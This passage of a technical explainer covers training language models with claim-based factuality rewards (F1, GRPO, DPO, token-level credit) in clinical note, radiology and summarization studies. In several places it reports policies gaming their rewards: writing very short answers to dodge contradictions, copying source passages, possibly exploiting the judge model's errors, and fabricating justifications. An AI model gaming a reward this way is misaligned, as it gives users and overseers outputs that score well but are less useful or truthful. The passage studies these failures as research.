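Adding scores also hides how much each one contributed to the total. The equal-weight sum gives the short and long notes from the earlier comparison the same 0.75, although one has no inventions and the other has two. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that adding rewards before comparing texts discards this information. *GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each reward separately within the group of texts written for one prompt before adding the rewards, which keeps a reward that varies widely from outweighing one that varies little. F1 loses the same kind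 of information because it also combines two numbers into one before the comparison.

### Training with different weights

An early experiment with reward weights shows that support and coverage don't always conflict. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, an older language model, to answer questions from supplied passages. Three small models trained on human annotations scored each answer's relevance, factuality and completeness, and the reward was a weighted sum of these scores. Wu and colleagues then changed only the weight on relevance.

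| Weight on relevance | Average answer length | Parts of sentences rated relevant | Sentences rated factual | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

As the weight fell, factuality and completeness rose together because the longer answers took more from the passages, but relevance got worse. Wu and colleagues describe relevance as precision and completeness as recall, but claim precision corresponds more closely to their factuality score. A claim-F1 reward would favour the longest answers here on both precision and recall, and it has no relevance term to penalise their lower relevance.

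They also removed one reward at a time. Without the relevance reward, the average length rose from 102 to 179 and the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, made little use of the passages and hallucinated often. Without the completeness reward, its answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information.

The same three scoring models that supplied the reward also produced these measurements, and they agreed with human annotations only 70% to 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues also read 30 sets of answers themselves, and 24 followed the pattern in the table.

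Chen, Jin and colleagues made the balance adjustable after training. Their model writes reports on chest X-rays, and the clinical part of its reward is λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall. A program converts each report into 14 labels for medical findings and compares them with the labels from the radiologist's report. During training, λ takes a random value between 0 and 1 for each example, and the model receives that value as an input. A hospital can then choose λ when it uses the model.

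Raising λ increased precision and lowered recall, as intended. F1 peaked at 0.571 when λ was 0.3, with a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.656. A version trained without the clinical reward had higher precision (0.546) but much lower recall (0.396).

The slopes of F1 at that precision and recall suggest that a model that followed the weights exactly would reach its best F1 at a λ of about 0.63, but the best setting was different. One possible reason is that the reward scores each report separately, while the test pools the findings from all reports. In practice, a team has to try several weights and measure the results.

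*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) compares coverage, precision and their harmonic mean as rewards for matching a summary's topics to those of its sources. Training on coverage alone raised coverage and lowered precision, and training on precision alone did the opposite. The harmonic mean balanced the two better. It also led to better scores for word overlap and similarity of meaning on the XScience dataset, though results on Multi-News were about equal. Because the rewards measured only topics, a summary could score well and still contain false claims.

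Giving recall some weight in the reward may matter more than the exact amount. In Li and colleagues' experiments, recall on LongWiki stayed between 0.678 and 0.695 at every recall weight they tested from 0.25 to 0.4. It fell to 0.434 when they removed the recall reward and put two thirds of the weight on truth and one third on checklist precision, and it fell further when they rewarded truth alone. Most of the loss on LongWiki therefore came from removing the recall reward, although they describe recall as falling steadily as the truth weight rises. They tested no recall weight between 0 and 0.25, so the smallest weight that would prevent the drop is unknown.

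Rewarding detail can make answers worse in ways that precision and the number of supported claims don't measure. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added λ log(1 + *S*) to their reward, along with a bonus when a judge model preferred the new answer to the original model's. With the bonus held constant, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increased the average number of supported claims from 29.0 to 44.2, while precision fell only from 68.1% to 67.0%. However, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's fell from 54.4% to 45.7%.

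## Turning the score into a change in the model

Once every text has a score, an algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. Jhaveri and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as do several other teams that train on claim scores. Older algorithms train a second model, typically as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues explain that GRPO doesn't need this second model, because the policy writes a group of texts for the same prompt and GRPO uses their average reward as the expected reward.

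### One step of GRPO

Suppose the policy writes three notes on the headache visit, with F1 scores of 0.58, 0.62 and 0.75. Multiplying by 10 gives rewards of 5.8, 6.2 and 7.5, which average 6.5. A note's *advantage* is its reward minus this average. The last two columns of the table show the same notes with *reward gating* at an F1 of 0.6, which leaves the first note with no reward.

| Note | F1 | Reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Gated advantage |
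| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.58 | 5.8 | −0.7 | 0 | −4.6 |
| Second | 0.62 | 6.2 | −0.3 | 6.2 | +1.6 |
| Third | 0.75 | 7.5 | +1.0 | 7.5 | +2.9 |

The algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the average, over the three notes, of:

*advantage* × log *P*(note | dialogue)

*P* is the probability that the policy gives to the whole note, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Without the gate, the adjustment makes the third note more probable and the other two less probable. Each adjustment is tiny, so the policy's writing changes noticeably only after many of them.

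A note's advantage depends on how the other notes score. The second note loses probability here, but it would gain if the other two had scored 0.50 and 0.55. It also gains when the gate is applied, because the gate lowers the average reward to about 4.6, even though the note's text and F1 are the same.

If all three notes pass, the gate doesn't change the advantages. If all three fail, every reward and advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the dialogues it handles worst, even if one note scored 0.58 and another 0.20.

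The gate also exaggerates small differences near the threshold. Notes scoring 0.59, 0.61 and 0.63 have advantages of −0.2, 0 and +0.2 without the gate, and −4.1, +2.0 and +2.2 with it. A single wrong verdict can move the headache note's reward by 0.4, so a verifier error could decide which notes pass. Jhaveri and colleagues chose the threshold by trial and found that gated training reached a similar F1 in two passes through the data instead of three.

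### Standard deviation and the KL penalty

Jhaveri and colleagues only subtract the group's average, and so do Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Chen, Asai and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. With this division, the three notes have advantages of −0.96, −0.41 and +1.38 without the gate and −1.40, +0.50 and +0.90 with it. The gate still changes the second note's advantage from negative to positive, but it now lowers the best note's advantage instead of raising it.

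Dividing by the standard deviation also gives small reward differences as much influence as large ones. Rewards of 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2 produce the same advantages as rewards of 4, 6 and 8. This keeps the policy learning from dialogues where its notes are all similar, but a gap of 0.1 may be only verifier noise. Subtracting the average without dividing looks safer for claim scores, though none of these three teams compared the two methods.

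Most versions of GRPO add a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from. In the form given by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, training maximises the average of:

*reward* − β log(*P*(text) / *P*₀(text))

*P*₀ is the probability the starting model gives the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to the β in *F*β). Suppose training has made each of a note's 300 tokens 10% more probable. The logarithm is then about 28.6, and with β = 0.003 the penalty is 0.086, which is small compared with a reward of 1. The penalty grows as the policy moves further from the starting model.

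The KL penalty can prevent some reward hacking. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on Binary RAR with β = 0.001, the policy learned to write very short answers, which contain few claims that a document could contradict. With β = 0.003, the answers stayed informative. The right value of β seems to depend on the model, since they settled on 0.003 for their 4-billion-parameter model but 0.001 for the 8-billion one. Jhaveri and colleagues' formula has no KL term. They may not have needed one, because recall already penalises very short notes and their training was brief.

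Some versions also limit how far one batch of texts can change the policy. With the settings in *BALTO*, a 2026 method for reducing hallucinations, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 28% in an encouraged text or fallen by 20% in a discouraged one.

### Training on stored texts

GRPO is an *online* method, which scores new texts throughout training, while an *offline* method scores a fixed collection of texts before training starts. Tian and colleagues had a Llama model write ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They scored each text by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. Then they paired up all the texts written for the same prompt, which gave 45 pairs for each person's ten biographies, and marked the higher-scoring text in each pair as preferred.

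They then trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, and it compares both with the starting model, which provides a built-in restraint like the KL penalty. The resulting model's error rate was 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions. Although the score measured only precision, the model also made more correct statements than it had before DPO.

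The three headache notes would make three pairs. The second note would be the preferred text in one pair and the rejected text in another. DPO uses only the order, so 0.62 against 0.58 counts as much as 0.75 against 0.58. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use DPO, they avoid such close pairs by keeping only the pair with the largest difference in precision for each prompt, and only if that difference is more than 0.1. The two texts must also be within about 10% of each other in length, because more accurate texts tend to be shorter and without this rule DPO trains the model to write short answers.

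*FLAME* (2024) applies preference training to a larger model, Llama-2 70B. Its baseline procedure first trains the model to imitate 3,200 human-written responses, then uses DPO on pairs of responses that the model itself ranked. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues list it with Tian's work among the methods that build preference pairs from automatic factuality scores.

Stored texts become outdated as the policy changes. The policy may start making errors that appear in none of the pairs, and, as Chen, Asai and colleagues note, the preferred texts still contain errors of their own. But the policy can't learn new ways to exploit the verifier's mistakes during training, because the texts it writes during training aren't scored. A team can also repeat the training with different settings without scoring the stored texts again. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' tests, scoring fresh texts gave much lower error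 rates than DPO, but in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' tests, the two methods had almost the same precision.

### Every word gets the same credit

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the finished text, GRPO gives every token in that text the same advantage. The third note in the example could be the long note from the comparison of F1 and *F*β, which had an F1 of 0.747 and contained two invented claims. Its invented claim about allergies gets the same advantage of +1.0 as its diagnosis. Every correct claim in the first note gets an advantage of −0.7.

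These mistakes partly cancel out over many notes. Removing the allergy claim from the original example note would raise its reward from 7.1 to 7.5, so notes without the claim score higher on average and the policy gradually learns to leave it out. But that 0.4 gain is small compared with the 1.7 gap between the best and worst notes in the group, so learning this takes many comparisons. If all three notes contain the claim, comparing them provides no evidence against it.

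Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *BALTO* that an average of 2.77% of the tokens in a model's answers to financial questions were hallucinated, yet 94.7% of the groups of eight answers included at least one with a hallucination. If a reward rejects any answer containing an error, nearly all the tokens it penalises are therefore not hallucinated.

### Giving credit to sentences and claims

One solution is to use the individual verdicts before the formula combines them into a single number. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reverses a sentence's advantage when its verdict conflicts with the whole text's score. An unsupported sentence in the third headache note would get −1.0 instead of +1.0, and a supported sentence in the first note would get +0.7 instead of −0.7.

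*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives each statement its own reward. The policy splits its answer into statements, compares each one with retrieved documents and rates how informative it is. A program then finds the words in the answer that match the statement and places the reward on the last of them. Each sentence also gets a reward for informativeness, so that the policy can't do well by saying little.

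BALTO gives −1 to each token responsible for an unsupported claim and spreads a positive total of the same size over the tokens of supported claims, without comparing texts with one another. In the original headache note, the unsupported sentence "She has no drug allergies" has five words and the supported sentences have 38. If each word is one token, each of the five gets −1 and each of the 38 gets 5/38, or about +0.13. If only part of a claim is wrong, such as a number, only that part gets −1. A text with no unsupported claims gets zero everywhere, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe statements.

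*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a total score for the text but applies it only to the tokens that state claims, not to those that express the model's confidence. The score adds 1 for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed penalty, ε, for every claim. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds ε, whereas under F1 this threshold depends on the current score. Pham and colleagues also assign credit by sentence, in a method called Authored-Sentence Credit.

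Offline training can ignore the misleading parts of a preference pair. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to label each sentence in a set of candidate answers as correct or incorrect. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the smallest share becomes the rejected one. DPO then skips the incorrect sentences in the preferred answer and the correct sentences in the rejected answer. Training therefore doesn't reinforce an invented claim in the preferred answer, but it doesn't discourage the claim either.

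All these methods are better suited to precision than to recall. Training can make the particular words of an unsupported claim less probable, but a missing claim has no words to adjust. For the headache note, BALTO would give no signal about the missing emergency instruction. A reward for including that instruction has to apply to the whole text, or at least to a section.

### Step-level scores for clinical notes

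Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, add steps to account for omissions. Their model scores the part of a note that contains the diagnosis and treatment plan. Each medical problem's description and each sentence about the problem are separate steps. The model also has a step after each problem for whether that problem's section is complete, and one after the last problem for whether the whole note is complete. A final step rates overall quality.

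For the training data, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote errors of three kinds: incorrect details, invented content and vague wording. These were inserted into good notes, and some steps were deleted to create omissions, which produced 9,680 flawed notes. Llama-3.1 8B was then trained to predict whether each step was correct. A note's score is the product of these probabilities. This penalises length, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. The completeness steps are meant to prevent short, incomplete notes from scoring highest.

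Wang, Gao and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of many notes and left training a policy on them to future work. Their results therefore show how well step-level scores judge notes, but are only indirect evidence of how well the scores would work as rewards.

### How much finer credit helps

Four studies compare a signal for the whole text with a finer one. In the BALTO rows, the whole-text signal is a GRPO reward equal to the share of correct claims.

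| Study and measure | Whole text | Finer signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B: average FActScore | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| Wen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B: average FActScore | 64.7 | 68.6 |
| BALTO, Qwen3-8B: answers without hallucinations, RAGTruth | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| BALTO, Qwen3-8B: answers without hallucinations, financial questions | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| Mask-DPO: correct sentences, judged by the training annotator | 68.4 | 77.5 |
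| Mask-DPO: same questions, FActScore | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues: choosing the note physicians preferred | 51.2 | 56.2 |

The finer signal performs better in every comparison, but often only slightly. Mask-DPO's advantage shrinks from nine points to two when the scoring is done by FActScore instead of the annotator that also labelled the training data. Training with Mask-DPO raised the model's precision on biographies from 30.3% to 39.4%, but part of that gain came from writing less, since the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

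In Wen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen gave fewer correct facts as the reward signal became finer, and the share of biography prompts it answered fell from 73% before training to 59%. With Llama, however, rewarding individual statements instead of whole answers increased the number of correct facts on all three test sets.

The clinical result is weak evidence. The test had 80 cases, so the gap between 51.2% and 56.2% is four notes. The team also reported the version of the model whose step-level scores did best on this test. The same model distinguished good notes from versions with planted errors equally well with either kind of score, at 98.8%.

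The evidence is strongest for BALTO, which beat the whole-text reward by 0.8 to 11 points across two models and three datasets. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, also preferred its answers in three of four comparisons. BALTO's performance depends heavily on how it assigns credit. On the financial questions, penalising each unsupported claim in full, instead of only the wrong part, lowered the share of answers without hallucinations from 92.5% to 82.4%. Giving every token of a supported claim a fixed +1 lowered it to 49.6%, although the answers became more informative.

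Finer credit also depends more directly on the verifier judging each claim correctly. When Li, Guo and colleagues relabelled 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated, the share of answers without hallucinations fell to 76.5%. Leaving 20% of the hallucinated tokens unflagged lowered it only to 87.5%. They conclude that wrongly flagging supported tokens does more damage, but there are far more supported tokens, so the first test corrupted many more labels. In a human check of 90 answers, about 19% of the claims their verifier flagged as hallucinated were not.

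### The cost of scoring

To compute claim F1, a language model extracts the claims from each note in one call, then gives many verdicts. The headache note needs 18 verdicts, or 19 calls if each verdict takes its own call. Jhaveri and colleagues trained on 800 dialogues, with three notes per dialogue and up to three passes through the data, for a total of up to 7,200 notes. At 19 calls per note, that would take up to about 137,000 calls. Real notes contain more claims, but a single call can return several verdicts. They trained the policy on a single A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres.

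Human checking would be far slower. Tian and colleagues cite rates for professional fact-checkers of about nine minutes per biography and $2,000 for 505 biographies. At those rates, 7,200 notes would take about 1,080 hours and cost about $28,500.

Jhaveri and colleagues extract the reference claims once per dialogue and store them, instead of extracting them again on every pass. This saves 1,600 calls over three passes, but each note still needs its own recall verdicts. Gating would save more calls, because stopping after two passes removes a third of the notes.

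The original VeriScore does most of its work in sequence and takes about two minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by sending all the sentences to the extractor at once, running the web searches in parallel, and then sending all the claims to the verifier together. They generated four responses to each of about 4,000 prompts. Scoring these one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, or 22 hours at five seconds each.

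That speed required eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B to extract and verify claims, running on 32 H100s, a faster GPU than the A100. Training the policy and generating its responses took another 40, so scoring used 44% of the GPUs. Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait but leaves the amount of computation about the same.

Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the computation. They saved web pages before training to avoid live searches, although they had to drop prompts with fewer than three usable pages. Binary RAR also checks the whole response in one call, which let them process two to four times as many responses as VeriScore in the same time. Four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100s were enough. However, a single verdict on the response doesn't identify which claim was wrong, so the reward can't credit or penalize claims individually.

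Wen and colleagues have the policy judge its own statements against the retrieved documents, so they need no separate verifier. With Llama, this worked slightly better than a fixed judge, averaging 68.6 compared with 67.9 for the best alternative. They warn that a model could learn to approve its own mistakes.

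## Results when the source is given

Researchers used factual accuracy as a training reward several years before they could rely on language models to extract claims. They started with radiology reports, where most of the important facts come from a short list of possible findings.

### Radiology reports

A chest X-ray report contains a detailed section of findings and a short summary. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write the summary from the findings. A rule-based program identified which conditions, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, each summary reported. The reward was the share of conditions on which the model's summary agreed with the radiologist's. On reports from Stanford University Hospital, training with this reward raised the average F1 across conditions from 55.9 to 65.9.

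However, a reward for word overlap (ROUGE) raised the same score to 63.2 without checking any facts, so most of the gain didn't depend on the factual reward. Two radiologists compared 50 summaries from a model trained on both rewards with the original model's, without knowing which was which. They judged the trained model's summary more correct and complete in 31% of comparisons and less so in 14%. They more often preferred the original model's summaries for fluency.

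Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, tackled the harder task of writing the report from the X-ray images. Their reward was an F1 score for the overlap in medical terms between the model's report and the radiologist's. Matching terms alone can reward a contradiction, because a sentence reporting a pleural effusion and a sentence ruling one out contain the same two terms. A second version of the reward therefore used an entailment model to reject terms from contradictory sentences.

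Miura and colleagues report that F1 on five common conditions rose 22.1 points, from 34.6 to 56.7, but the lower score is from an older system built differently. Their own system reached 54.9 with a reward for general similarity of meaning, so the factual reward added only 1.8 points. It raised recall from 67.5 to 73.2 and left precision at 46.3. The version with the entailment check had higher precision (50.3), lower recall (65.1) and the same F1 (56.7). The study's radiologists compared the older system only with the version that had no factual reward.

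Later radiology rewards are based on more than single terms. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) use RadGraph, which extracts findings and the relations between them, and report improvements of up to 14.2% and 25.3% on measures of correctness and completeness. In *Beyond N-grams*, Wang, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward correct medical terms first, then gradually shift the reward towards the overall diagnosis. Their model beat the next best by 10.8% on data from outside its training set. Microsoft's *UniRG* uses reinforcement learning with clinical rewards and reports the best results so far across several datasets.

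When the input is an image, there is no source text to check claims against. Rewards that instead use the radiologist's report have the same weakness as DocLens's original reference notes, because a correct finding that the radiologist left out counts as an error.

### Summaries and citations

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, removed the need for a human-written reference. Their policy wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, and the reward was an entailment model's log probability that the article supported the summary. Training raised the share of summaries that this model classified as supported from 63.9% to 94.7%.

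Human raters, told to reject a summary for any slight deviation from the article, accepted 27.3% of summaries before training and 56.6% after. Their acceptance rate rose 29 points, almost as much as the entailment model's score, which rose 31, so the gain was real. But the final score still overestimated the share of grounded summaries by 38 points.

A majority of raters rejected 39 of 100 summaries from the trained model, and 28 of these contained small additions, such as names, numbers or job titles, that weren't in the article. The entailment model had accepted most of them, so training on its verdicts could not remove those errors. It probably accepted them because it relied on facts from its training data as well as the article.

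The policy also learned to include less detail, and the average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's label for a summary changed during training. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a place or a cause, and in 13 it had made a detail vaguer, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". A stronger KL penalty kept the average length at 20.1 tokens, but raters accepted only 39.0% of those summaries. The smallest of three models wrote summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

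The raters still thought the shorter summaries conveyed the main point better, with approval rising from 61.6% to 78.0%. That preference is reasonable for a one-sentence news summary, but a clinical note that leaves out a cause or a date may be less useful. The summaries also contained little extra copying, whereas Pham and colleagues found that rewarding supported sentences encourages copying in answers based on retrieved passages.

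Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, combined support with coverage. Llama-2-7B answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited them. It gained or lost reward for three things:

- whether the answer included each item on a list of key information;
- whether the cited passages supported each sentence ("citation recall");
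- whether each citation contributed to that support ("citation precision").

Despite its name, citation recall is closer to claim precision, because it doesn't detect missing content. Coverage depends on the first reward.

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the best results came from training the model to imitate its own highest-scoring answers and then applying reinforcement learning. This raised citation precision from 68.0% to 76.3%, citation recall from 74.8% to 77.8%, and coverage of key information from 35.6% to 40.1%. Reinforcement learning alone gave smaller gains, with coverage reaching only 36.0%.

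Huang, Hu and colleagues also measured the effect of removing rewards, using models trained only to imitate their own best answers. Without the two citation rewards, citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.7% to 49.5%, while coverage rose by one point. Without the coverage reward, coverage on QAMPARI, where each answer is a list, fell from 17.5% to 12.6%.

On ExpertQA, which wasn't part of the training, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%. The answers were apparently no more accurate, though, since FActScore barely changed, from 83.5 to 83.8.

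### Claim F1 for clinical notes

Jhaveri and colleagues at Oracle Health made claim F1 the only reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SOAP notes, which have four parts: the patient's account (subjective), observations and test results (objective), the assessment and the plan. They used 1,000 dialogues, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and also tested the model on ACI-Bench, a separate set of doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o extracted and judged the claims.

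| Test set and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same collection as training: before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Same collection: after three passes | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| Same collection: after two passes with gating | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| ACI-Bench: before training | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| ACI-Bench: after three passes | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |
| ACI-Bench: after two passes with gating | 0.896 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

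F1 rose by 5.0 points on the first test set and 3.5 on ACI-Bench. Jhaveri and colleagues give these gains as 6.9% and 4.6%, which are relative to the starting scores. The untrained model's reported F1 on ACI-Bench, 0.753, is slightly inconsistent with its reported precision and recall, which give an F1 of at most 0.751. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

On the first test set, the share of unsupported claims fell by about a third after training, from 15.6% to 10.1%. The share of reference claims missing from the notes fell by about an eighth, from 35.4% to 30.8%. Some reference claims may not belong in a note, because GPT-4o extracted them from the whole conversation.

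Precision rose 5.5 points on this test set and recall rose 4.6, but F1 was about 1.7 times as sensitive to recall as to precision. Multiplying each gain by the corresponding slope of F1 attributes about 2.9 points of the F1 increase to recall and 2.1 to precision. On ACI-Bench, recall rose twice as much as precision.

Precision may have risen so much because dropping a doubtful claim is easier than finding a missing one. Adding supported filler or using wording that GPT-4o accepts more readily would also raise precision. Note lengths and claim counts would help to separate these explanations, but Jhaveri and colleagues don't report them. Filler seems less likely, because GPT-5, their second judge, preferred the trained model's notes for brevity.

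### Weaknesses in the clinical evaluation

The same GPT-4o evaluator supplied both the reward and the main results. The policy hadn't seen the test dialogues, so it couldn't have memorised them, but if it had learned to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes, its score would still rise. The ACI-Bench results have the same limitation, because GPT-4o judged those notes too. Random errors by GPT-4o would make the measured gain in precision smaller than the real one, while errors that depended on wording could make it larger.

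The prompt is another concern. Jhaveri and colleagues told the model that an F1 score would measure how well the note covered a list of required facts, and instructed it to maximise that score. They used this prompt for both training and evaluation, so the comparison with the untrained model is fair, but the gain might differ with the kind of prompt a clinic would use. Their description of the score is also inaccurate, because it mentions relevant facts and headings, and the precision formula checks neither.

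GPT-5 provides a partly independent test. It read each ACI-Bench dialogue with one note from the untrained model and one from the trained model, chose the better note on four criteria, and listed each note's hallucinations and omissions. Jhaveri and colleagues report in their abstract that GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes for factuality, completeness and brevity, but in their results they write that it preferred the two models' notes almost equally for factuality. It did find fewer hallucinations in the trained model's notes, and fewer omissions, especially in the patient's account and the plan.

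The near-tie on factuality could be consistent with the precision scores. On ACI-Bench, the share of unsupported claims fell only from 11.4% to 9.2%. In a note with 25 claims, that is about half an unsupported claim fewer, which a judge comparing two whole notes could easily miss. The larger gain in recall fits GPT-5's preference for the trained model's notes on completeness.

The test was also not blind. The prompt labelled the notes "Base" and "GRPO" and always put the untrained model's note first. A language model can probably identify GRPO as a training method and may favour its output for that reason. Such a bias would make the results for completeness and brevity less reliable, but the near-tie on factuality would be stronger evidence that GRPO did not improve factuality. Removing the labels and randomising the order would have been easy.

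No clinician rated the notes, so the study doesn't show whether the added facts were useful or the remaining errors dangerous. It also reports no error bars. If F1 had a standard deviation of 0.1 across notes, the average over 200 test notes would have a standard error of about 0.007. A gain of 0.05 would then be far larger than chance differences between notes would explain, but the 0.002 gap between training with and without gating could easily be chance. This rough calculation doesn't cover variation between training runs, which could be larger.

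The claim that gating speeds up training has weak support. Jhaveri and colleagues compare two passes with gating to three passes without it, but they don't report the ungated model's score after two passes, which may have been just as high. The gate probably affected only a minority of notes, since the average F1 was already 0.73 before training and the threshold was 0.6. On ACI-Bench, the gated model also gained less than half as much precision as the ungated model.

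Jhaveri and colleagues call their gains a "conservative lower bound" because the dialogues were clean and the original model was already good. The training collection, which they credit to NoteChat's creators, consists of synthetic conversations based on clinical notes. Such conversations probably contain little that doesn't belong in a note. Real visits would leave more room for improvement, but more small talk, interruptions and unclear speech would also make extraction and checking harder. Without a test on real visits, we can't tell whether the gain there would be larger or smaller.

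They also compare the trained model only with the untrained one, not with models trained on example notes, a ROUGE reward or claim precision alone, so a simpler method might have produced some of the improvement. In Zhang's radiology experiment, rewarding word overlap alone produced about three quarters of the gain.

### Explaining medical reports to patients

Xie, Chen and colleagues at Baidu (2026) tested more alternatives in *G-CARL*. In their task, a patient uploads images of a medical report, such as blood test results, and asks a question about it. The model then explains the report in plain language. They combined three rewards: a claim score (weight 0.4), a checklist score (0.3), and a score for organising the model's reasoning in a set format (0.3).

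For the claim score, a verifier checks whether each claim is supported and whether it is relevant to the patient's report or question. A claim counts as valid only if it passes both checks. The score is F1@K, counting only valid claims as correct, with the target *K* set separately for each case. If *V* of an answer's *T* claims are valid and *V* is at most *K*, the score equals 2*V*/(*T* + *K*), which has the same form as F1 with one-to-one matching. Suppose the verifier rejected the headache note's allergy claim as unsupported and its bus claim as irrelevant. With six valid claims out of eight and *K* = 10, the score would be 12/18 = 0.67. Adding filler would lower this score but raise Jhaveri's F1.

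The test for support is less strict than requiring claims to be grounded in the patient's report. The verifier searches about 54,000 drug instructions, textbook passages and guideline passages, and accepts a claim if the retrieved evidence doesn't contradict it. If it finds no explicit evidence, it can still accept a claim that reflects medical consensus. The score therefore measures medical truth more than grounding. This suits explanations, which have to go beyond the report, but would be too lenient for a record of a visit.

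The claim score doesn't depend on which valid claims an answer contains, so the checklist is meant to ensure that the important ones are there. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a checklist for each case, and clinicians revise it. Essential items have weights of 4 or 5, and optional ones have weights of 1 or 2. Answers lose points for mistakes such as ignoring the patient's main concern.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 test cases. GPT-5.2 assigned the overall score, which covers accuracy, expression, and how well the answer meets the patient's needs.

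| Training | Claims supported | Checklist items covered | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.5% | 60.7% | 1.63 |
| Imitating reference answers | 94.2% | 63.4% | 1.72 |
| One overall score from a judge model | 95.9% | 65.5% | 1.77 |
| Checklist and format rewards | 95.4% | 64.1% | 1.72 |
| Claim and format rewards | 95.8% | 62.8% | 1.75 |
| All three rewards | 96.6% | 72.2% | 1.83 |

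With all three rewards, the share of unsupported claims fell by almost half, from 6.5% to 3.4%. But training with a single score from a judge model as the reward produced most of that reduction. Across the four models that Xie, Chen and colleagues trained, the full method beat the judge reward by only 0.1 to 1.7 points on supported claims. It led by more on checklist coverage, by 1.2 to 6.7 points.

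With only the claim and format rewards, checklist coverage rose by just 2.1 points, probably because the policy could reach the claim score's target number, *K*, with any relevant facts. Adding the checklist reward raised coverage by another 9.4 points. Training with a reward based on FActScore gave an overall score of 1.78, which achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain over the untrained model.

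Three clinicians also compared answers to the 250 cases without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the full method to both imitation and the judge reward, by 136 to 85 for medical accuracy and 106 to 64 for meeting the patient's needs. This is stronger evidence than GPT-5's labelled comparison of clinical notes. However, the clinicians judged the combined effect of all three rewards, so their preferences don't show how much the claim score contributed.

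The reported scores are averages over three runs. These were probably repeated tests of the same model, not repeated training, because models that Baidu didn't train also have three runs. The trained 8-billion-parameter model didn't match the best general model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no training for this task. 98.1% of Gemini's claims were supported, and it covered 80.3% of checklist items.

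### Reasoning and general models

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's reasoning less grounded. In *GRACE* (2026), Qwen3 models answered questions about a supplied text, and the reward was an F1 score for the final answer rather than for individual claims. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave better answers after training, but the faithfulness of its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6 under one judge model and from 68.2 to 64.8 under another. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised faithfulness under both judges and improved answer scores from 53.5 to 56.0 on one task and from 39.1 to 40.1 on the other.

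*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a larger effect in models that search for medical evidence before answering. When the reward depended only on the answer, the share of fabricated justifications rose from 16.5% to 31.8% during training. Adding a gate for faithfulness to the evidence cut it to 4.7% without reducing accuracy. The team built its own faithfulness test, which is based on entailment and can miss misleading emphasis or a missing caveat. The result still suggests that grounding doesn't necessarily improve when answers do.

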